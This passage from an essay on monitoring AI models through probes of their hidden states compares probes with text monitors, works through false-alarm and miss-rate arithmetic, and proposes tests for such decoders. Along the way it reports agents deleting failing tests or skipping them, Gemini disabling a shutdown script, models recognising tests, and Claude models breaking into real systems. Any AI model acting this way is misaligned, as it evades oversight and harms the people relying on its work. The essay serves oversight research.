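The text monitors were slightly better at judging finished responses, and Qwen3Guard caught the largest number of harmful responses early. The rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms and easily beat the fine-tuned text monitor on unfinished responses. It needed about 1/750,000 of Qwen3Guard's computation, because the model had already computed the hidden states. For a company with heavy traffic, using less computation could matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

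However, anyone who reads a harmful answer can see it is harmful. Guan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the question of what a model is considering. They collected 1,250 attempts by Qwen3-4B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and had the monitors predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. They replayed Qwen3-4B's prompts and reasoning through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probes to that model's hidden states, not Qwen3-4B's own.

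| Monitor | Information it received | AUC over all attempts | AUC within the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned text monitor | Prompt | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Rolling probe | States from the replayed prompt and reasoning | 0.696 | 0.597 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | Prompt and reasoning | 0.672 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt and reasoning | 0.649 | 0.798 |

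The probe has the highest overall score, 0.696, but it is the best of four, and the other three scored between 0.432 and 0.640. The last column compares harmful and safe attempts at the same prompt, so a monitor can't do well there by detecting risky prompts. By that measure, both text monitors that were given the reasoning scored clearly higher than the probe.

The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning contains warnings about the coming answer, which is how Guan and colleagues interpret it. But it couldn't have revealed anything that the reasoning left out, because the probed model, Qwen2.5-32B, received only the words that Qwen3-4B had written. Testing for unwritten thoughts would require probes on Qwen3-4B's own hidden states.

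### Whether the alarm comes in time

Google's probe scores a prompt before Gemini starts its reply, so an alarm can prevent the whole reply. But the probe can't use evidence that appears only once the model begins to write. Anthropic's system also scores the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

Scoring unfinished text complicates the training, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position a weight in training that depends on its current score z:

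weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage counts about 1,100 times as much (e⁷), so the probe can classify a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. During training, z is an average over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from looking like an attack.

In Guan and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard would typically raise its first alarm about 34 tokens into a 1,000-token response, and the rolling probe about 143 tokens in. The researchers note that these positions don't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content. An alarm after 143 tokens is too late if the dangerous instructions were in the first paragraph. The figures also exclude responses that never triggered an alarm.

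The deadline is clearer for a coding agent, because a command has no effect until a program runs it. The program could wait for the probe's score, which takes almost no time to compute. A second model or a person takes longer to review the command. If the agent has to wait for that review after every alarm, false alarms will slow its work, but if it carries on, the reviewers may only be able to limit the damage. That might be acceptable for a deleted test, which the developer can usually restore from an earlier version of the code, but not for confidential data sent to a stranger.

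A slow alarm can still be useful when an incident unfolds over days. Henry quotes OpenAI's claim, in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, that the company's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. That monitor was not running at the time, and OpenAI made the claim knowing how the incident had unfolded. The monitor also reads text, so the claim is not evidence for probes.

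### New versions of a model

Further training can change where a model stores information, so a probe built beforehand may start to miss cases without any sign that something is wrong.

Developers can fairly easily fit a misuse probe to a new model, because the labels describe the text of an exchange and remain correct when a different model processes it. Anthropic developed its method on Claude Sonnet 4, and the final system uses hidden states from Sonnet 4.5. A probe for a model's own misconduct is harder to replace. Suppose developers have recorded 500 moments at which an old coding agent was about to delete a test. A new agent given the same text may have no intention of deleting anything, which would make the old labels wrong. The developers would need new examples, and a better-behaved agent would supply fewer of them.

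A probe's threshold can be unreliable even when the model stays the same. Guan and colleagues set thresholds to give false alarms on 5% of safe responses, using a sample of 51. On further responses from the same model and the same kinds of attack, the four probes raised false alarms on 10% to 19% of safe responses, while the text monitors stayed close to 6%. The small sample must explain part of this, but probably not all of it, because the text monitors' thresholds came from the same 51 responses.

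Developers could avoid refitting by leaving the probe on one fixed model and replaying other models' text through it. With the rolling probe on Qwen2.5-32B, AUC on finished responses was 0.971 for that model's own text, 0.962 for Qwen2.5-1.5B's and 0.887 for Qwen3-4B's. The averaging probe's AUC fell further, from 0.982 on Qwen2.5-32B's text to 0.844 on Qwen2.5-1.5B's and 0.784 on Qwen3-4B's. The fine-tuned text monitor scored 0.955 on Qwen3-4B's text.

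The arrangement did protect a model whose own safeguards had weakened. Guan and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data, which raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50%. Replacing every response that the rolling probe flagged with a refusal lowered the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. But replaying text requires running a second large model, so the probe no longer saves computation, and it has no access to anything the monitored model leaves unwritten.

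Developers must also be careful about how they use an alarm, because training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less informative.

### Categories chosen in advance

People had to name and label what each of these probes detects. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules about weapons information, and security experts labelled cyberattack requests for Google. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and says its probes can detect it in real time.

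A probe for one behavior can miss others. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and a probe for reward hacking has weights (1, 0). A state with a strong reward-hacking pattern, (3, 0), scores 3. If an agent is considering something that nobody anticipated, and the model represents it as (0, 5), the state scores 0 even though the pattern is stronger, because the probe's weight on the second number is 0.

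Real categories overlap, so a probe may sometimes detect more than its developers had in mind. A probe trained on other ways of cheating might well respond to an agent deleting a failing test, which is a familiar form of reward hacking. It might or might not respond if the agent considers leaving a note that tells the next agent to skip the test, and developers can't measure how often it does until they have thought of this behaviour and collected examples. Google's results are a reason for caution, because the selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives, even though they belonged to the category it was trained to detect.

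Adding more capable monitors behind the probe doesn't necessarily help detect new kinds of misconduct. In Anthropic's system, the Haiku classifier receives only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on. If a new kind of misconduct had no effect on the probe's score, only about one case in 18 would reach the classifier, which might miss it because Anthropic trained the classifier to detect weapons information. A general-purpose reviewer or investigative agent, like those in OpenAI's system, has a better chance of recognizing it. But if probes choose which cases it reviews, it will rarely receive behaviour that doesn't raise their scores.

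The misuse probes also had an easier task than detecting an unspoken thought, because people or other models could label the training examples by reading them. The probes' success therefore shows that hidden states can provide, with little computation, information that is also in the text. Readers could not label an exchange for something the model considered but never wrote. Donnelly and colleagues used their marked model to get labels for one such thing, unspoken recognition of a test, but their probes did not detect it reliably.

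## What validation a safety check would need

How accurate a decoder has to be depends on how people use its output. An investigator might use it to get ideas about why a model misbehaved. A monitoring team might use it to choose which actions to review. A developer might take a clean result as evidence that a model isn't considering anything harmful, and release the model on that basis. A decoder that is good enough for the investigator could be dangerously misleading for the developer.

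### Suggesting, alerting and certifying

A decoder that only suggests hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as someone checks them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs this way in their audits. The NLA descriptions led them to badly translated training data, which would have explained Claude's replies in Russian even if the descriptions had been lucky guesses.

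Validation should also show that the decoder leads investigators to the right explanation faster than simpler methods would. Smith and colleagues give an example where simpler methods were enough and no one needed to examine hidden states. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or shut down. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

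An alarm has to meet a higher standard. Its users need to know how often it misses harmful actions and how often it flags harmless ones in the kind of traffic it monitors. Individual false alarms are still acceptable, because a reviewer checks each case before anyone acts on it.

Certification is the hardest use because it relies on the decoder's output containing no sign of harm. Nobody reviews such cases, so nobody catches a miss. The model may have no harmful plan, but it may also have one in a form the decoder can't read, or at a layer or token the decoder didn't read. The output may also describe the plan in words that the reader doesn't recognise as harmful. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems, partly because it is difficult to prove a negative. Nanda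 asks whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed something.

Even a perfect search for malicious thoughts might not be enough because, as a reader commented on Nanda's post, an AI could do people great harm while trying to help them.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose that coding agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A decoder catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

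true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

A second check can make the workload manageable. If a reviewer model also catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones reach a person. These figures assume that the decoder and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer tends to misjudge the same harmless commands as the decoder, and so confirms 20% of the false alarms, a person has to check 2,000 false alarms to find the same 8 true ones.

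Serious incidents can be even rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for evaluations in which Claude models with accidental internet access had broken into real systems. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and no others as severe.

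Both scans read text, but incidents would be similarly rare for anyone searching with a decoder. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Even an accurate decoder can miss incidents if nobody runs it on the conversations that contain them.

### How many tests a clean result needs

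To measure a decoder's miss rate, testers need cases in which they know the harmful state is present. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n when n is large

The table uses the exact formula:

| Independent positive cases, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
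|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all such incidents could still have found these four. The four were also similar, since the same partner had built all the evaluations involved. The Taboo test for activation oracles used 20 models, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a miss rate of 14%.

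A single miss raises the number of cases needed from 300 to about 475 for an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, and from 3,000 to about 4,700 for 0.1%. Near-duplicates don't count as independent cases. If testers make 300 cases by rewording 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the decoder either catches or misses all the versions of a scenario, they have only 10 independent cases. Even with no misses, the upper bound is then 26%.

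Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. A decoder used as the only safeguard would therefore need to catch at least 3,000 independent positive cases without a miss. In the comments on the post, Nanda says he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models, but he thinks that level might be possible for a well-studied model in an area where researchers know the correct answers reasonably well.

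The miss rate also determines how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a concealed objective, and their decoder raises false alarms on 1% of models without one. If the decoder finds 90% of concealed objectives, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.1%. If it finds only 30%, the probability falls to about 7.3%. The auditors can't tell how reassuring a clean result is without testing the decoder on models known to have concealed objectives.

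### Why planted cases may not represent real ones

Nobody has 3,000 confirmed examples of a deployed model secretly considering sabotage, so testers would have to plant most of their cases. The upper bound then applies only to real cases that resemble the planted ones. Suppose 80% of real cases do, and the decoder misses 0.1% of those but half of the rest:

overall miss rate = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

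The decoder could pass all 3,000 tests and still miss one real case in ten.

Smith and colleagues are wary of models trained to have a hidden trait. They hold projects that use such models to a higher standard because they think it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalize. They also describe a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. Planted cases could easily be just as explicit, because their creators have to think of the harmful idea first and usually put it into words.

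Models may also recognise planted cases as tests. Smith and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. Henry argues that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this doesn't obviously defeat a reading of its computation. This is a good reason to develop decoders, but people still need tests to find out whether a decoder works. If the model recognises those tests, a decoder could pass by detecting the recognition instead of the harmful plan.

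Experiments on planted cases may understate the advantage of decoding a model's hidden states over questioning it. Another reader of Nanda's post points out that companies train a chatbot's outputs far more carefully than researchers train those of a model organism. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in experiments than on a real product, whose hidden states might still be informative. But a larger advantage over questioning wouldn't lower the decoder's own miss rate.

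Replaying real runs could supply some cases that nobody planted. Researchers could stop a real coding agent just before a command and let it continue from that point 200 times. If it deleted the test in 10 of those runs, deletion was a possible outcome from that hidden state, even if the agent edited the configuration file in the original run. The researchers could then check whether the decoder's signal was stronger at points where deletion was more frequent. Replays still wouldn't fully establish what the agent was considering at each point, because it might think of deletion only after the replay began, and an option it considered but always rejected would never appear in the results.

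### A test programme

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that would turn a question about a model into a testable criterion and produce data that meets the criterion, in a way that people can justifiably trust. One example question is whether a model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to if asked. Developers would train the assistant on a large collection of experiments on the model under study. People testing a decoder could also begin by choosing a criterion. The table separates steps with a published basis from inferences based on the failures and calculations already described.

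| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Turn the question into a testable criterion | Published proposal by Steinhardt |
| Plant kinds of states that the decoder has never seen | Smith and colleagues recommend testing on different data; holding out whole kinds is an inference |
| Fix layers and thresholds beforehand | Inference, though Sion fixed the method in advance for one test |
| Score the results blind | Smith and colleagues cite blinded audits as a good example |
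| Compare with text-only and matched-model baselines | Smith and colleagues and Sion recommend baselines; the matched model is an inference |
| Intervene on the decoded state | Published proposal by Sion |
| Include known positives | Sion used them; the sample sizes are an inference |
| Repeat the tests for each new model | Inference |

For the coding agent, testers should check whether it would become more likely to delete the test if deletion became more attractive. They can measure this by changing the reward for a passing test and replaying the same moment. This is a better criterion than "Is it considering deleting the test?", which is too vague to score.

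One team would then plant several kinds of misconduct in copies of the agent. Some copies might delete tests, and others might rewrite the expected answers, report false results or leave notes telling the next agent to skip a test. The people building the decoder would see only the first two kinds, and the final evaluation would use the other two. If it used only new examples of test deletion, the decoder could pass by recognising deletion and still miss every other kind.

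The builders would also have to choose the layer, the alarm threshold and any word list before they saw the test cases. Suppose a useless decoder has a 5% chance of passing at any one setting. Someone who tries 20 independent settings and reports the best one has a 64% chance of a pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). This matters especially for NLAs, because in the Haiku audit the only NLA that revealed the hidden objective was at a layer that earlier research had pointed to.

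Blind scoring prevents people from interpreting the output to fit the answer. An NLA might describe the agent as "tidying up the test suite". A scorer who knows the agent is about to delete a test would probably count this as a success, but one who doesn't know might see nothing wrong. The scorers should therefore decide whether to raise an alarm before they learn which cases are positive, and most of the cases should be harmless.

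The baselines show whether the hidden states add anything. In the text-only baseline, a capable language model reads everything the agent has read and written. If it does as well as the decoder, the developer could use a text monitor instead. In the matched-model baseline, the same text is processed by a copy of the agent that had the same training except for the planted misconduct. If the decoder raises alarms equally often for both models, it is responding to the text. Smith and colleagues consider baseline comparisons crucial for work on new methods. Their own experience supports this, since they had expected probes based on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data and found that this was mostly false.

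A decoder can work as an alarm without intervention tests, but these tests matter for certification. The decoder might be reading a copy of the plan that the agent doesn't use, and further training could then change or remove that copy while leaving the plan intact. The decoder is less likely to be reading an unused copy if strengthening and weakening the decoded state changes the agent's behaviour as predicted.

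Testing on known positives also needs to continue after the decoder goes into use, because a broken decoder and a harmless agent can both result in no warnings. Fifty known cases are enough to reveal a large failure. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 60%, the decoder would catch about 30 of them instead of about 45, a drop that would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

How often to repeat the full programme depends on how quickly decoders go out of date. In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader worried that agents will keep learning after their release. Someone predicted in reply that further training would break interpretability tools only if it used a sizeable share of the original computing power, and that developers could then afford to refit them. Even if refitting is affordable, confirming a miss rate below 0.1% takes another 3,000 independent positives from the new model.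 Certification would therefore take far more work to maintain than an alarm, which could stay useful with a higher miss rate.

### How far researchers would rely on decoders

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who is among the most hopeful about interpretability, suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, developers can discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

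Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda now thinks that people who make this argument recognise the flaws of behavioural tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Nanda is less sure that these problems are permanent, because large numbers of AI researchers might find solutions that people can't foresee.

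Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence, because its errors can differ from those of other methods. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and a decoder misses 50%. If their misses are independent, only 10% of harmful actions get past both, half as many as with the text monitor alone. If the decoder catches only actions that the text monitor also catches, 20% still get through. Testers should therefore measure how many of the text monitor's misses the decoder catches, as well as its overall accuracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda also describes becoming a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

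To avoid having to prove a negative, one reader of the post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they cover. A further concern was that many pieces that make sense individually could combine to do something unexpected. Running only the understood part would give certification a firmer basis than finding nothing suspicious, but nobody in the discussion claimed to be close to being able to do this.

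Nanda also co-authored Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme, in which researchers judge methods by their results on tasks that can be scored. Smith and colleagues say they spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores without learning much about whether the tools were useful, and learned more by trying them on specific tasks. The NLAs that kept improving at reconstruction while getting worse at some tasks are a good argument for this approach.

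Critics of the programme think it could crowd out deeper research. One commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, so demanding a clear path to impact may exclude the most important work. Another answers that most progress comes from small practical improvements. Smith and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

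*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on a metric, whatever scores well survives, whether or not it leads to understanding. It argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because no one can trace which part of a hidden state produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor.

Whether this objection matters depends on how the decoder is used. Good results on realistic cases are enough for an alarm, even if nobody understands why the decoder works. Understanding would be much more valuable for certification, because good results on known cases are weak evidence about unknown ones. Smith and colleagues recommend regularly looking for ways a task could diverge from the real goal, and replacing the task when it does. But when the goal is to detect unspoken plans, people may not notice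 the failures that would show the task has diverged.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that the team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Its December 2026 priorities include monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic science. Monitoring requires flagging problems and finding causes requires good hypotheses, so neither depends on certifying that a model is harmless. Lindsey also writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy methods that read hidden states. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey's team tends to explore freely and use scored tasks mainly as a final check.

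Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is more optimistic about full understanding, and argues that most of the mixing of concepts within neurons isn't arbitrary, because a neuron grows by adding functions related to the ones it already has. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that people need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Design problems and weak tools had made the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely, look incoherent. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

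Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many of the jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be connected. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Another responded to the Titanic and to text that seemed unrelated, but the next word was often "boat". The tool missed this because it had checked only the preceding words. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the exact percentages depend on the definition of a single job.

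If this is right, investigators could check a decoder's output against the network's own neurons, without relying on a second model that might produce false information. That would help more with suggesting and testing hypotheses than with certification. A network with a million neurons has two million positive and negative sides, so leaving 2% to 4% unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained sides. A plan could also involve many neurons, and someone could understand each of them and still miss what they do together. Cammarata's percentages don't measure how often someone could find such a plan.

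Developers already have to make claims about the absence of danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. This is sounder than relying on one decoder finding nothing, though some of the evidence may share weaknesses. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

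Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. With only the report, the reviewers could not plant test cases, score a decoder blind or measure its miss rate. An outside body that wanted to certify a model from its hidden states would need the model's weights, or a developer willing to run those tests for it.
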